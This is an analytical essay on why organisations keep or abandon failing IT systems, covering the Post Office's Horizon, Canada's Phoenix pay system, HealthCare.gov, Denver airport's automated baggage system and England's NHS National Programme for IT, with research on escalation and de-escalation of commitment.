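Employees who defend a system they know is faulty fail differently from those who should have known about the faults but never asked. The theory of escalation fits the first group well, but the second made no decision that could escalate. An organisation can produce both groups at once, because those who know have reason not to tell the rest.

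Admitting faults in Horizon threatened the Post Office's past prosecutions, because in many of them Horizon's figures were the main evidence that any money was missing. If a bug could create a false shortfall in one branch, a defence lawyer could ask how the Post Office knew the same had not happened in another. A single admission could therefore reopen many old cases, including some in which nobody had yet found a bug, and each new conviction added to the number that could be called into question.

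Compensation was a future expense rather than a sunk cost, and the Post Office might avoid it for as long as the denial held. The denial therefore made financial sense for the Post Office, but it made no sense for the country, because the subpostmasters had already suffered the injury and silence only added new victims. Lloyd (2026) reports in *Post Office scandal* that by October 2026 the compensation schemes had paid out more than £1.7 billion and settled 87% of claims. Postmasters have until summer 2027 to apply.

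Financial compensation is only part of the redress. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's summary of its first volume (2025) describes people who died before receiving compensation. It also shows that the harm ranged from being held liable for small sums to being wrongly imprisoned.

High exit costs may explain why the Post Office kept Horizon, but not why it kept prosecuting people based on the system's figures. It could have prevented most of the harm without abandoning the software, by investigating disputed shortfalls and telling defendants about known bugs instead of treating the figures as proof. It had largely given up such prosecutions by 2015, and Horizon kept running.

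Replacing the software has proved hard even for managers who want to be rid of it. The Post Office hired IBM to replace Horizon in 2015 but dropped the plan the next year. It later began building its own replacement, which it hoped to have in branches by 2025, then abandoned that approach too and looked for a product to buy. Horizon has to record sales, cash and stock across thousands of branches and connect to the banks and other companies whose services they offer. A new system must do all of that from its first day, in branches that cannot close for long while staff learn to use it.

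Even buying a product took longer than planned. In June 2026 the Post Office put off signing the contract for a third time (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). It extended the standstill period, a gap between choosing a supplier and signing that lets losing bidders object. In August OneView Commerce (2026), an American software company, announced that it had won the contract for the new sales system, which is one part of the replacement programme and still has to reach the branches. In late 2026, almost seven years after the High Court's ruling, the Post Office was still using Horizon.

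The legal danger has lasted as long as the software. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, police were waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before recommending criminal charges, and its publication had been delayed until September 2026 at the earliest.

### Phoenix: a system with no way back

Canada's government admitted fairly soon that its Phoenix pay system was failing, but the admission did not help it stop using the system. Phoenix was meant to pay about 290,000 federal employees. It went live in two stages, in February and April 2016, and employees soon reported being underpaid, overpaid or not paid at all.

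The government had planned for Phoenix to save about C$70 million a year by reducing staff. Before Phoenix, departments had their own pay advisers, who knew the local rules and corrected mistakes by hand. The government replaced about 1,200 of them with roughly 550 staff at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, many of them new to the work. It booked the savings on the assumption that Phoenix would work. When it did not, the centre had to correct far more errors than planned with less than half as many staff as before.

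The software was also less capable than the original design. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2018 that the officials in charge had removed or postponed functions, including retroactive pay processing, to stay within budget. They had also cancelled a pilot that might have exposed the problems, and they had no contingency plan for the launch.

Rolling back Phoenix would have required the old pay system and people who could run it. The government had retired the roughly 40-year-old system as departments moved to Phoenix, and many of the pay advisers had left or taken other jobs. It would have had to rebuild a pay office for most of the federal government while wages, which it could not suspend, were due every two weeks. Few other systems have so short a deadline. A city, for example, can suspend a crime-prediction tool for a month while it decides what to do.

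Keeping Phoenix was costly too. By mid-2017, more than 150,000 employees were waiting for the pay centre to deal with their requests, and the Auditor General put the total value of outstanding overpayments and underpayments at more than C$520 million. A Senate committee warned in 2018 that the problems could cost C$2.2 billion by 2023, compared with a budget of C$310 million for the whole programme, including the move to Miramichi.

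To rebuild its staff, the government hired hundreds of people, but experienced advisers had to take time away from processing pay to train them. Errors also led to more errors. If an employee's promotion was entered late, their pay had to be recalculated, which might change a later payment or a tax slip. A backlog like this can therefore grow even if the software gets no worse.

In its 2018 budget the government announced that it would move away from Phoenix. It then tested commercial products and in 2025 contracted Dayforce, a payroll software company, to build the replacement. It planned to move departments over in stages while Phoenix ran alongside for several years. This time officials were sensibly avoiding a single irreversible switch, but Phoenix therefore has to keep working for years after the government decided to replace it. Meanwhile, the Treasury Board recommended ending public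 reports on what Phoenix costs. PSAC's *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement from the largest federal union, objects that workers "are still living with the consequences". Without those reports, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether each further year of Phoenix costs more than a faster exit.

The decisions that trapped the government came before the launch. Officials went ahead with an incomplete system despite warnings, which looks like escalation. The theory explains much less after April 2016, because a new minister with no attachment to Phoenix would have had the same payday to meet and the same staff shortage.

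### When persistence is reasonable

Some scholars think the word "escalation" is too harsh on managers. Nicholas Berente and three co-authors reviewed hundreds of papers on failing IT projects and found four standards by which people justify continuing. Zulkey (2023) summarises them in *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*. The economic standard is based on costs and returns, and the innovation standard on being first or modernising government. The engineering standard is based on trust in technical experts to finish the job, and the managerial standard on rules and who has the right to decide. Berente concludes that escalation is "perfectly rational by some logics".

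Large organisations argue this way, which is why a report full of cost overruns may fail to stop a project whose supporters never defended it on cost. The review also found that return on investment and innovation are the most prominent criteria before approval, while practical concerns about cost, technology and management gain weight after launch. Organisations often reduce their commitment in response to external criticism or new management.

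The claim that these decisions were rational is weaker as a defence of them, because almost any choice is rational by some standard. The prosecutions of subpostmasters were consistent with a managerial logic in which the rules made branches liable for losses, but the people harmed by that logic had no part in choosing it. A defence would have to show that continuing was reasonable once the harm to them was counted.

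Continuing to run a troubled system can pass that test, because nobody knows in advance whether the system can be saved. Mähring and colleagues credit Helga Drummond with the point that managers risk either paying for a doomed effort or ending one that would have succeeded. Research on famous failures shows only the first risk, because nobody finds out when an owner switches off a system that one more month would have fixed.

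The stopping rule from the first section can account for this by treating repair as a bet. In an invented example, an owner thinks a system has a 50% chance of being fixable. If it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of working. An attempt costs 5, including the harm the system does meanwhile, and a working system would be worth 40 more than withdrawing it. Each failed attempt is further evidence that the system can't be fixed.

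| Attempt | Chance that the system is fixable | Chance that this attempt works | Expected gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/4 | 10.0 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1/6 | 6.7 |
| Third | 1/5 | 1/10 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 1/9 | 1/18 | 2.2 |

The owner should try twice and then withdraw, because the third attempt costs 5 and returns only 4 on average. An observer who sees only two failed repairs and a third request for money can't tell whether the owner is being stubborn, because that depends on whether the owner lowered the estimated chance of success after each failure. Owners who write down their estimate before each attempt would at least leave evidence of that.

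HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, is the best-known case in which persisting with a failing system worked. It opened on 1 October 2013 to people in 36 states. Only six people enrolled on the first day, and about 27,000 in the first month. Critics called for delays, and a cautious outsider might have concluded from those weeks that the site should be abandoned.

The government brought in Jeffrey Zients, a former budget official, to lead the repair, and added engineers from outside the original project. It made one contractor responsible for coordinating the others. The team tracked response times and error rates and worked through a ranked list of faults. By 1 December officials reported more than 400 fixes and an error rate below 1%. More than five million people had chosen a plan through the site by the time the first enrolment period closed in spring 2014.

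Withdrawing the website would have been hard to justify. The law set deadlines for getting insured, and the alternatives to the website were weaker than they looked, because staff who took applications by telephone had to enter them into the same system. Many of the faults were also ones that engineers know how to fix, such as too little capacity and poor coordination among contractors. A team could see within days whether a change had helped.

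Phoenix's managers had much less of this. A pay error might appear months after the event that caused it, and correcting it took someone who understood one of many collective agreements. HealthCare.gov's new managers also had no past decisions of their own to defend. That fits Staw's theory, but they brought skills and authority as well, and one successful repair cannot show which of these mattered or how often repair works.

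### Unwilling or unable?

An owner that would refuse a tested alternative, with trained staff, at no cost is unwilling to stop using the old system, while one that would accept at once is unable to stop without that help. Canada's government would surely have accepted in 2017. The Post Office is harder to classify. It tried to replace Horizon in 2015, long before it accepted in court that the system had caused false shortfalls. It could present a new system as modernisation, so it could want one and still refuse to admit what the old one had done.

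The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In a survey of 42 information systems auditors by Keil and Robey, summarised by Mähring and colleagues, organisations that turned away from a failing project had clearer criteria for success, evaluated the project more regularly and stated their limits more publicly. They also more often separated the people who approved a project from those who evaluated it. The survey is small and relies on auditors' recollections, but these practices cost little to adopt and are consistent with the finding that people favour their own choices. They would address reluctance to abandon a system, but would not have restored Canada's pay advisers.

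An owner that cannot stop using a failing system would have benefited from spending money earlier to keep the old method and its staff until the new system had proved itself. Managers tend to resist this because running two systems cancels the savings that justified the purchase. In Canada, the expected savings were C$70 million a year. Giving up a year of them as a precaution seemed expensive in 2015, but the sum looked small by 2018.

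An organisation that is reluctant to abandon a system can also become unable to. An owner that insists its system works has no reason to pay for a fallback or find out what leaving would involve, and the cost of leaving keeps rising. By the time the High Court ruled on Horizon, branches had depended on it for about two decades, so even a manager who fully accepted the judgment still needed the system to keep them open.

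## How did Denver airport get out of its automated baggage system?

Getting rid of Denver's automated baggage system took two decisions, eleven years apart. When the system failed its tests at the new airport in 1994, the old airport, Stapleton International, was still open and earning money, so the city had a working fallback, which Canada's government lacked when Phoenix failed. In August 1994 Mayor Wellington Webb ordered a conventional baggage system so that the new airport could open, and the automated one was reduced to handling part of one airline's traffic. That airline, United, stopped using what remained in October 2005. Strictly, only the 2005 decision withdrew a deployed system, because in 1994 the automated system had not yet carried a paying passenger's bag.

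### Carts, tracks and jams

Denver's farthest concourse is about a mile from the terminal, and the airport's planners thought that tugs pulling luggage carts would be too slow. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994), a briefing by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the automated system they chose instead. Staff would put a bar-coded tag on each bag at check-in, and laser readers would scan it. A conveyor belt would then drop the bag into a small cart passing on a track. Electric motors would drive the carts at up to 24 miles an hour, while photocells and radio readers along the track would let the computers route each cart to the right place. The design had about 4,000 carts, 17 miles of track and more than 150 computers. Bags had to reach the aircraft within 20 minutes, and the computers had to keep sending empty carts to where the next bags would appear.

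In tests, one fault led to another. At one spot a photocell could not detect a pile of jammed bags, so the machinery kept adding to it. After a jam, the software lost track of which carts were full and sent them more bags, which fell onto the track and caused the next jam. Carts bumped into each other near the loading points and fell out of sync with the conveyor belts, so bags dropped between the belts and the carts. Other carts tipped over on sharp corners, according to The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005).

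Richard de Neufville, an engineering professor at MIT, told the newspaper that the builders had expected the system to work well even at the limits of its capacity, which left no room for ordinary errors. A textbook queue shows why running near capacity is dangerous. If bags arrive at random and a line uses a share ρ of its capacity, the average number of bags at the loading point is ρ/(1 − ρ). On a line that can load 65 bags a minute, the average is 12 bags when 60 arrive each minute, but less than one when 30 arrive. Denver's tracks were far more complicated, but the remedy was similar. *The Baggage System at Denver* predicted that United would make the system work only by "drastically reducing its complexity and performance", and the 1994 settlement cut the required rate from 65 bags a minute per line to 30.

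### The contract and the delay

The city had already rejected this design once. In 1990 two consulting firms warned that there was too little time to finish an airport-wide automated system by the planned opening in October 1993, according to the chronology in GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995). One of them, Breier Neidle Patrone Associates, proposed automation only for Concourse B, which United would use, and simpler equipment elsewhere. The city instead chose tugs and carts throughout. In July 1991 it switched to an airport-wide automated system because its aviation director wanted one common system and baggage experts at United and American Airlines assured him that it could be ready. Several airlines later wrote to the city to question whether the plan was feasible.

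BAE Automated Systems, a Texas company that was already designing United's system, won the contract in May 1992 for $195.6 million. Other sources give prices between $175.6 million and $250 million. Some of the difference comes from change orders, which cut the price by $23 million and then raised it again in steps. The change orders that GAO lists through the end of 1993 bring the price to $193 million, the same figure as in its 1994 briefing. In May 1993, five months before the planned opening, a city engineer noted that BAE had not begun developing the software for a key system that would control and route the carts.

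The airport opened in late February 1995, 16 months late and after four postponements. Besides the baggage system, construction problems and the fire safety system also contributed to the early delays. The delay became much more expensive on 1 January 1994, when payments on the airport's debt began. GAO estimated the cost up to the opening as follows.

| Cost of the delay | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating deficit, January 1994 to February 1995 | 230 |
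| Backup baggage system and changes to the automated one | 86 |
| Income that the new airport would have earned | 37 |
| Fees for issuing more bonds | 8 |
| Total | 361 |

Webb used a larger number, $33 million a month, or about $1 million a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Denver Airport to Bypass Balky Baggage Mover*. GAO subtracted what Stapleton was still earning, so its figure for the deficit was lower, averaging $13 million a month in the first half of 1994 and nearly $19 million a month after that.

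### 1994: the "temporary" backup

The first large-scale test, in February 1994, ended in major failures. In April the city invited reporters to watch BAE move 7,000 bags, and they saw piles of clothes under the track. Webb postponed the opening indefinitely but at first stood by the system, saying the airport would not open until he had seen it work.

In May the city hired Logplan, a German consulting firm, to assess the system and find a quicker way to open the airport. Logplan recommended building a conventional baggage system and bringing the automated one into use in smaller pieces. BAE promised to have everything ready by 9 October, but Webb had heard such promises before and did not believe it. On 4 August he announced a backup system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts.

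Building the backup made financial sense even if the automated system could eventually work. GAO first put the backup's cost at about $51 million and later at $63 million. The airport was losing nearly $19 million a month, so even the higher sum would pay for itself if the airport opened four months sooner. Some engineers thought the automated system might need another two years. Webb also had political reasons to hurry. Television had shown the machinery flinging luggage about, at least one bond house had cut the city's credit rating to just above junk, and his critics said he wanted the airport open before his re-election campaign.

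United objected to the city's plan to use tugs and carts as a backup. The city needed United's consent because its agreement with the airlines did not allow the airport to open without a fully working automated system, according to American Banker's *United helps cover Denver airport's delay*. A United executive complained that the airline had been given an hour to review the plan. The city expected tugs and carts to deliver bags in 20 to 25 minutes, but United thought they might need 50 for the most remote gates. United also expected to need 600 baggage workers on top of about 1,100 at Stapleton.

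In September the city, United and BAE settled. United would deal directly with BAE, which would simplify the system and send more of the carts to Concourse B. A later change order released BAE from its obligation to serve all the concourses. When the airport opened, the automated system handled United's outbound luggage, while Concourses A and C used tugs and carts. This arrangement was close to what Breier Neidle Patrone had proposed in 1990.

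MIT Sloan Management Review points out that Webb was careful to call the backup temporary, which spared officials from admitting that the original decision had been a mistake. The label was formally accurate because BAE still had to automate Concourse A by the end of August 1995, but it missed that deadline. According to Voice Media Group's *Inside the Beltway*, the airlines on Concourse C were content with tugs and carts and never wanted the automated system back.

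### 2005: United switches off the rest

United's use of the system shrank further after the opening. Aviation Week's *Denver Automated Baggage System Down, United Says* reports that on 22 December the airline limited the system to outbound bags, after a software problem took all of it down during pre-Christmas testing. United later got it to handle some transfers between flights, but it kept breaking down regularly.

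In June 2005 United announced that it would return to manual baggage handling, and it stopped using the automated system on 6 October. It expected to save $1 million a month in maintenance. United told Computerwoche that reducing the cost of lost and damaged bags mattered more, but the article, *United axes troubled baggage system at Denver airport*, gives no figure for that saving. United had tried manual handling of transfer bags over the summer, and a manager said that mishandled bags in July were down sharply from a year earlier. This is weak evidence because it covers one month and comes from United itself, but United still did more testing than the city had done before buying the automated system for the whole airport.

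Abandoning the system took another ten years, partly because the pressure that had made Webb act disappeared on opening day. The system's failures no longer kept the airport closed at a cost of $1 million a day, and the remaining losses were scattered through United's maintenance bills and baggage claims. United had wanted automation from the start because it needed to turn planes round quickly in Denver, and the simplified system met at least part of that need. The case for abandoning it grew stronger as the equipment aged and needed more maintenance, and as hand-held scanners let baggage workers track each bag in a way the designers had not foreseen.

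United's financial problems then forced it to decide whether to keep the system. It had filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and fuel prices rose sharply in 2005. Bankruptcy alone does not explain the timing, since the airline kept running the system for almost three years after filing. Escalation of commitment may also have contributed, but United's public statements may not reveal this, because the company was cutting costs everywhere and had every reason to present the decision as a way to save money.

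Mark Keil, who has studied the case for years, told Computerwoche that the system should have been abandoned in 1994. If United could have saved $12 million a year throughout, waiting ten years cost it about $120 million in maintenance. The actual cost was probably lower, because maintenance bills were smaller when the equipment was new and United would have needed to hire more baggage workers. Even in 2005, United expected the extra handlers to offset the maintenance jobs it cut.

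By then, United could also abandon the automated system fairly easily. Webb had ordered tugs and carts as a backup so the airport could open. United's workers had used them for inbound luggage for years, so the airline already had the staff, vehicles and routes to move the rest by hand.

### The bill after the shutdown

United owed the city $60 million a year for the baggage system until 2025, as part of a lease costing about $200 million a year. It owed the $60 million whether or not it used the system, so the payments should not have affected the decision whether to abandon it.

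In November 2003, United had passed up a chance to end the payments. A company in bankruptcy can reject leases it no longer wants, but United agreed to keep its Denver lease. Its chief executive told staff that the agreement was good for the airline, the airport and Colorado (Tilton, 2003, *Discusses new lease at Denver International Airport*). By 2005, lawyers for both sides said that United could stop the payments only by leaving bankruptcy and filing again, according to Fox News' *United wants to lose baggage system*.

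United instead negotiated a tentative deal in December 2005 for the airport to assume $184 million of the baggage debt in return for a promise to bring more connecting passengers through Denver, according to Associated Press' *United Airlines, Denver Airport Reach Deal* (2005). The next May, as part of an exchange of gates, the airport agreed to pay off another $110 million. AviationPros' *Denver Gate Deal Permits Frontier, United To Grow Presence* (2006) put United's saving from this second deal at about $10 million a year. Together the deals moved $294 million, about half of the outstanding $600 million, from the airline to the airport. The airport planned to cover the $184 million from passenger fees, cash reserves and cheaper borrowing. Writing down the system left the airport with a $44.5 million loss in 2005 instead of a $40.5 million profit.

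The $600 million debt seems to have covered more than the automated system, which cost about $230 million to design and install. An airport spokesman said in 2005 that the conventional system had cost $70 million and that the delay had added $340 million in interest. These three costs total $640 million. If the debt covered all of them, United was still paying in 2005 for the delay in opening the new airport.

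United and Continental contributed $36.5 million towards the cost of the delay in the first half of 1994, and the city agreed to reimburse United for the $35 million of changes to the automated system. Bondholders who sued over what the city had disclosed about the baggage system settled for $4.5 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *Restructuring helps Denver airport extend United hub commitment*. FlightGlobal reported years later that United was negotiating to pay off the debt on 220,000 square feet of unused baggage space under Concourse B.

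### Four phases of backing out

The Denver case is also the source of a well-known model of de-escalation. *De-escalating information technology projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the city's retreat into four phases, each with activities that help a manager move on to the next. The table compares these phases with the events of 1994 and with those of 2005, which came after the study.

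| Phase | What managers need to do | The city, 1994 | United, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Notice bad results and respond to outside pressure | Tests fail in front of reporters, and federal agencies investigate | Breakdowns have gone on for years, and bankruptcy and fuel prices add pressure |
| Re-examining the course of action | Find out how large the problem is and redefine it | Webb stops asking how to fix the baggage system and asks how to open the airport | United looks for savings at every airport it uses |
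| Searching for alternatives | Get independent evidence and win acceptance for another course | Logplan recommends a conventional backup | United tries manual handling of transfer bags |
| Carrying out an exit | Prepare the people affected and manage impressions | Webb announces a "temporary" backup, then has to bargain with United and BAE | United announces the change in June, stops in October and renegotiates its debt |

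The second phase explains the most about what happened in 1994. While the goal was to make the baggage system work, each failed test was a reason to spend more on it. The daily cost of delay pushed Webb to see the goal as opening the airport instead, and the system was only one slow way of doing that. Keil and Montealegre doubt that he would have considered a stopgap without that pressure.

The phases are less tidy than the table suggests. Logplan's review served both to measure the problem and to find an alternative. Webb announced his exit before he had prepared United for it, which the researchers count as a mistake, so the model is partly a description of what he did and partly advice on what he should have done. United announced its decision in June, before it had the July results of its trial. The four phases do not explain why United, which had known about the breakdowns for a decade,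 moved on to the next phase in 2005 rather than 1998.

### How much can one case support?

*De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* says the researchers developed the model inductively from a single case they followed over time. That method is good for finding out how a decision unfolded, but researchers can't test a model on the same events they used to build it. Keil also already had part of the idea, having written with Robey in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (1999) that managers must recognise a problem before they can correct it.

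Keil and Montealegre then applied the phases to Taurus, a share settlement system that the London Stock Exchange cancelled in 1993 before it went live, and concluded that they fit. This is weak support because they chose a second project that they knew had ended, and the phases are broad enough to fit almost any ending. People rarely stop a project without first noticing a problem and considering alternatives. Organisations that kept going would be a harder test. The Post Office had most of the model's elements and still runs Horizon, so those elements are evidently not enough to make an organisation abandon a system.

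The exit that the model explains was also only partial. Keil and Montealegre define de-escalation as any reduced commitment to an earlier course of action, so redirecting a project counts as well as abandoning it. Denver had met that definition by 1995, but Keil later judged that the project should have been cancelled in 1994, so in his view Denver had not gone far enough.

*De-Escalating IT Projects* compares the Denver model with two rival approaches, which rest on different evidence. Iacovou and Dexter asked 38 IT consultants, over three rounds, to rank ten actions for rescuing a runaway project. They treat such a project as a crisis, in which managers contain the damage, restore their credibility and learn from what happened. Pan and colleagues studied a British local council whose electronic purchasing system stalled in testing. The council paid the supplier another £150,000 for a redesign,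 but the problems came back, and development stopped until the people involved agreed on a new plan. Pan's team therefore treats de-escalation as getting people to give up one commitment and accept another. This view describes Webb's trouble with United better than the search for a technical alternative does.

The comparison finds that neither the Denver model nor Pan's helps an organisation avoid the next failure, while the consultants' approach offers little guidance on detecting one. The article combines all three into six steps (prevent, detect, disrupt, re-evaluate, implement and learn) and adds a five-level scale of how ready an organisation is to follow them. At the fourth level, staff can report bad news without fear. The advice is sensible, but the article reports no test of whether organisations higher on the scale stop failing projects sooner. Mähring and colleagues explored which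 roles people have to fill for de-escalation to happen, rather than the phases it goes through.

All of this research concerns projects still in development or testing, so it offers little guidance for an owner in United's position, with a system in daily use and a lease that outlasts the system.

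## What did it take to dismantle England's national health records programme?

The British government announced in September 2011 that it would dismantle England's National Programme for IT, which was in use but unfinished. Every hospital trust (a local organisation of the National Health Service, or NHS) had the programme's digital X-ray system, but most were still waiting for the patient records system that was its main purpose. Hospitals could not do without the X-ray system, and the government had signed contracts to pay for the records system.

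### What the government had bought

The Labour government launched the programme in 2002. In *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, describes the programme's central aim as an electronic record for every patient in England. The record would have two parts. A summary record would give staff key facts such as allergies, and a detailed record would hold the full medical history, which the patient's family doctor (GP), hospital and community services could all read.

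The Department of Health awarded five ten-year contracts for the detailed records in 2003–04, worth about £5 billion in total. Each gave one supplier a region: BT had London, Fujitsu the South, Accenture the East and the North East, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) the North West and the West Midlands. The suppliers were to install systems everywhere by the end of 2007 and finish adding functions by 2010. The Department would pay for a system only once it was working, and the programme's leaders boasted of how tight the contracts were (Digital Health, *Department close to settling 10-year NPfIT legal battle with Fujitsu*, 2018).

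Six months before the announcement, the suppliers had delivered far fewer systems than planned.

| Detailed care records systems | Original contracts | Contracts in March 2011 | Delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute (general hospital) trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
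| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Even the 19 hospital trusts had incomplete software. Electronic prescribing on the wards, for example, was left for a later release. In late 2009 Lorenzo, the system CSC was developing for the NHS, had 3,128 known defects, while the contract allowed no more than 700. CSC had meanwhile installed 81 interim systems in trusts that could not wait for Lorenzo.

The national systems were much further along. The N3 broadband network and the Spine, a group of applications that identify patients and let other NHS systems exchange information, were complete and in routine use. Choose and Book, which lets GPs book hospital appointments, was available almost everywhere but handled only 52% of first outpatient referrals, compared with the 90% originally expected. The summary record was furthest behind, with 5.8 million records out of a possible 54 million.

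### Half the hospitals for 93% of the price

Auditors reported delays as early as 2006. Accenture then set aside $450 million for expected losses and left the programme, and CSC took over its regions in 2007. That year the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, reported that suppliers had barely begun to introduce the clinical software. But in 2008 the auditors still thought the original vision could be achieved, only four years late, according to the National Audit Office's earlier report, *The National Programme for IT in the NHS*. A minister who wanted to carry on could take all this as evidence only that the programme was late.

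The Public Accounts Committee's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) also warned that taxpayers might still have to pay the suppliers if trusts decided not to take the records systems. The Department had promised the suppliers customers, but it could not easily force trusts to buy.

Labour ministers began to scale back the programme later that year. They cut £600 million from the budget and let hospitals keep existing systems and add to them. In March 2010 the Department renegotiated BT's London contract. BT would supply 15 hospital trusts instead of 31 and none of the 1,243 GP practices it had originally agreed to cover, but the price fell only from £1,021 million to £948 million. Tailoring the software to each hospital had made it more expensive. The Public Accounts Committee complained in its *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that BT received £9 million a site for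 systems that NHS organisations outside the programme had bought for under £2 million.

### Why new ministers could call it a failure

A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010 and at first made few changes to the programme. That September it cut another £700 million from the budget and announced that local NHS organisations would make their own decisions about IT, continuing a shift that Labour had started. It also promised to honour the existing contracts, under which suppliers could still receive up to £2.9 billion.

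The National Audit Office's report of May 2011 made that position harder to defend. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion already spent on detailed records was not value for money, and found no grounds for confidence that the next £4.3 billion would be. According to Collins's *Summary of today's National Audit Office report on £11.4bn NHS IT scheme*, the Department replied that "the original vision was flawed". The prime minister ordered a review by the Major Projects Authority, a new unit in the Cabinet Office.

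The Department of Health's press release of 22 September 2011, *Dismantling the NHS National Programme for IT*, announced that the reviewers had decided the programme could not deliver its original intent. Its first paragraph notes that the programme began "under the last government", and Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, called the programme an example of unpopular schemes that earlier leaders had imposed on NHS staff.

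Labour ministers would have found this much harder to say because the decision had been their own. Responsibility for the decision seems to have mattered more than party loyalty. The BBC's *NHS IT debacle shows public accounts committee strength* describes a hearing in May 2011 at which the committee's Labour chair, Margaret Hodge, was as incredulous as her Conservative colleague Richard Bacon. New ministers were enough to change what the Department would say in public, since the officials hardly changed. Sir David Nicholson, the NHS chief executive, had been responsible for the programme under Labour, and he also wrote to local chief executives about dismantling it.

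Ministers also had something to gain. The Guardian's *Scrapping the National Programme for IT* suggests that the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, was glad to talk about a Labour failure while his own health bill was in trouble in the House of Lords. It also notes that the press had already reported the programme's end more than once. The review came from a part of government outside the Department, and ministers refused to publish it in full, according to Smulian (2011), in *Ministers put an end to NHS national IT programme*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the reviewers were as critical as the politicians.

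### A promise of 160 hospitals

The new ministers inherited Labour's contracts for the failed programme. CSC's were the largest, at £3.1 billion for 220 trusts in the North, Midlands and East. CSC was years late, but the Department's position was weaker than this delay suggested. It had agreed to make 160 trusts available to take Lorenzo and could not do so, which meant each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

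The government's own policy made this worse, because ministers could not let hospitals choose their own software and also guarantee a supplier 160 hospitals as customers. Officials conceded to the Public Accounts Committee in 2011 that cancelling CSC's contract might cost more than completing it. The committee also found that the Department had paid CSC £200 million in advance that April and had left the payment out of a memorandum that discussed advance payments.

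In September 2012 the Department of Health and CSC agreed to end CSC's exclusive rights and let trusts decide whether to take Lorenzo. The Department's *IT agreement to save the taxpayer over £1 billion* presents this as a triumph. But HSJ's *CSC disputes DH announcement on deal to end national IT programme* reports that the company and the Department published contradictory statements about a deal to settle their remaining obligations.

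A year later, the terms were still not final. The Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) gives the expected cost of CSC's contract as £2.2 billion, including £572 million for Lorenzo on the assumption that 22 trusts would take it. The Lorenzo portion comes to £26 million per trust, although some of that money may have gone on development. The contract now cost less, but more than half of its original price remained even though most of the hospitals were no longer included.

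### Fujitsu: removing the supplier and keeping the system

The Department had already cancelled its contract with Fujitsu outright in May 2008, after ten months of arguing over who should pay for changes to the software. Fujitsu called the changes new requirements, while the Department said most were repairs needed to make the system fit for use.

By then, eight hospital trusts in the South were running Millennium, a records system made by the American company Cerner and installed by Fujitsu. Removing it would have put patients at risk, so Fujitsu had to keep it running until someone else could. The contract no longer limited Fujitsu's prices, and its maintenance charge doubled. The Department had paid Fujitsu £71 million up to the termination, and it paid another £80 million for the year before BT took over. BT then agreed to move the sites, upgrade most of them and run them until 2015 for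 £257 million. The Department had no market price to compare this with, so it hired consultants to judge whether the offer was reasonable.

Before ending the contract, officials compared Fujitsu's latest offer with the alternatives. After adjusting for risk, they estimated that CSC would cost £119 million less than Fujitsu and BT £8 million more. The comparison, as the auditors reproduce it, has no separate line for damages Fujitsu might claim. Officials chose BT because it was the only other supplier with experience of Millennium, although more of the hospitals the Department surveyed wanted CSC's product.

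Fujitsu sought £700 million. Digital Health's *DH loses Fujitsu dispute* (2014) reported that the Department had spent £31.5 million on lawyers in the four years to 2013 and lost the case in 2014. In September 2018 Digital Health reported that the Department had paid £65 million and was close to settling for about £400 million more. Neither side confirmed these figures. If they are right, Fujitsu received roughly £616 million in all, more than half the value of its contract, for providing eight trusts with a first version of the software. Digital Health's *The husky that came back to bite* criticises the government for publishing neither the ruling nor its reasons for ending the contract, so that other departments could learn little from it.

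Digital Health understood that the dispute had also affected the Department's negotiations with CSC. After one cancelled contract had led to a £700 million claim, officials had good reason to prefer a bad settlement with CSC to another cancellation.

### Which parts survived

The government abandoned the central programme, but its systems kept running. It disbanded the national board, gave each component its own senior official, and stopped trying to put the same records system in every trust. Most of the hospitals dropped from the programme had never received a system, so the withdrawal did not disrupt them, though they had to wait longer and look for another supplier.

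The national systems would have been harder to switch off because they had replaced what came before, and doctors would have objected to losing them. The Department of Health's *Final benefits statement for programmes previously managed under the National Programme* (2013) reports that NHSmail, the national email service, had led local organisations to close 1,482 of their own email services. Hospitals had stopped using X-ray film and the chemicals to develop it, and one trust did so within two days. The average time from starting a scan or X-ray to finishing the report had fallen from 144 hours to 42.

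The same statement gives each component's costs and estimated benefits up to March 2012, in 2004–05 prices. The figures for the main components show why the government treated them differently.

| Component | Spent (£m) | Estimated benefits so far (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital imaging | 924 | 905 |
| Choose and Book | 281 | 821 |
| N3 network | 848 | 675 |
| Spine | 1,007 | 421 |
| Care records, London | 749 | 21 |
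| Care records, South | 683 | 27 |
| Care records, North, Midlands and East | 2,038 | 479 |

The Spine was meant to let other systems work, not to pay for itself. The figures for London and the South are harder to excuse, though a new records system usually takes years to save much. Even there, the systems BT had installed stayed in use. The Department expected the software in the North, Midlands and East to last into the 2020s, more than a decade after it was announced that the programme was over.

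Ministers had a reason to praise the systems they kept, because doing so made the loss look smaller. According to the 2011 press release, about two-thirds of the £6.4 billion spent went on the successful systems. In the auditors' breakdown, delivering and running national systems cost £2.9 billion, or 45% of the total. Even including all central management costs, the share is only 58%.

### Why the totals differ

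Newspapers have given the programme's cost as anything from £6 billion to £13 billion. Most of these figures are correct answers to different questions.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £12.7 billion | The auditors' 2008 estimate for the whole programme |
| £11.4 billion | The 2011 estimate, which assumed a cut of £500 million that CSC had not yet accepted |
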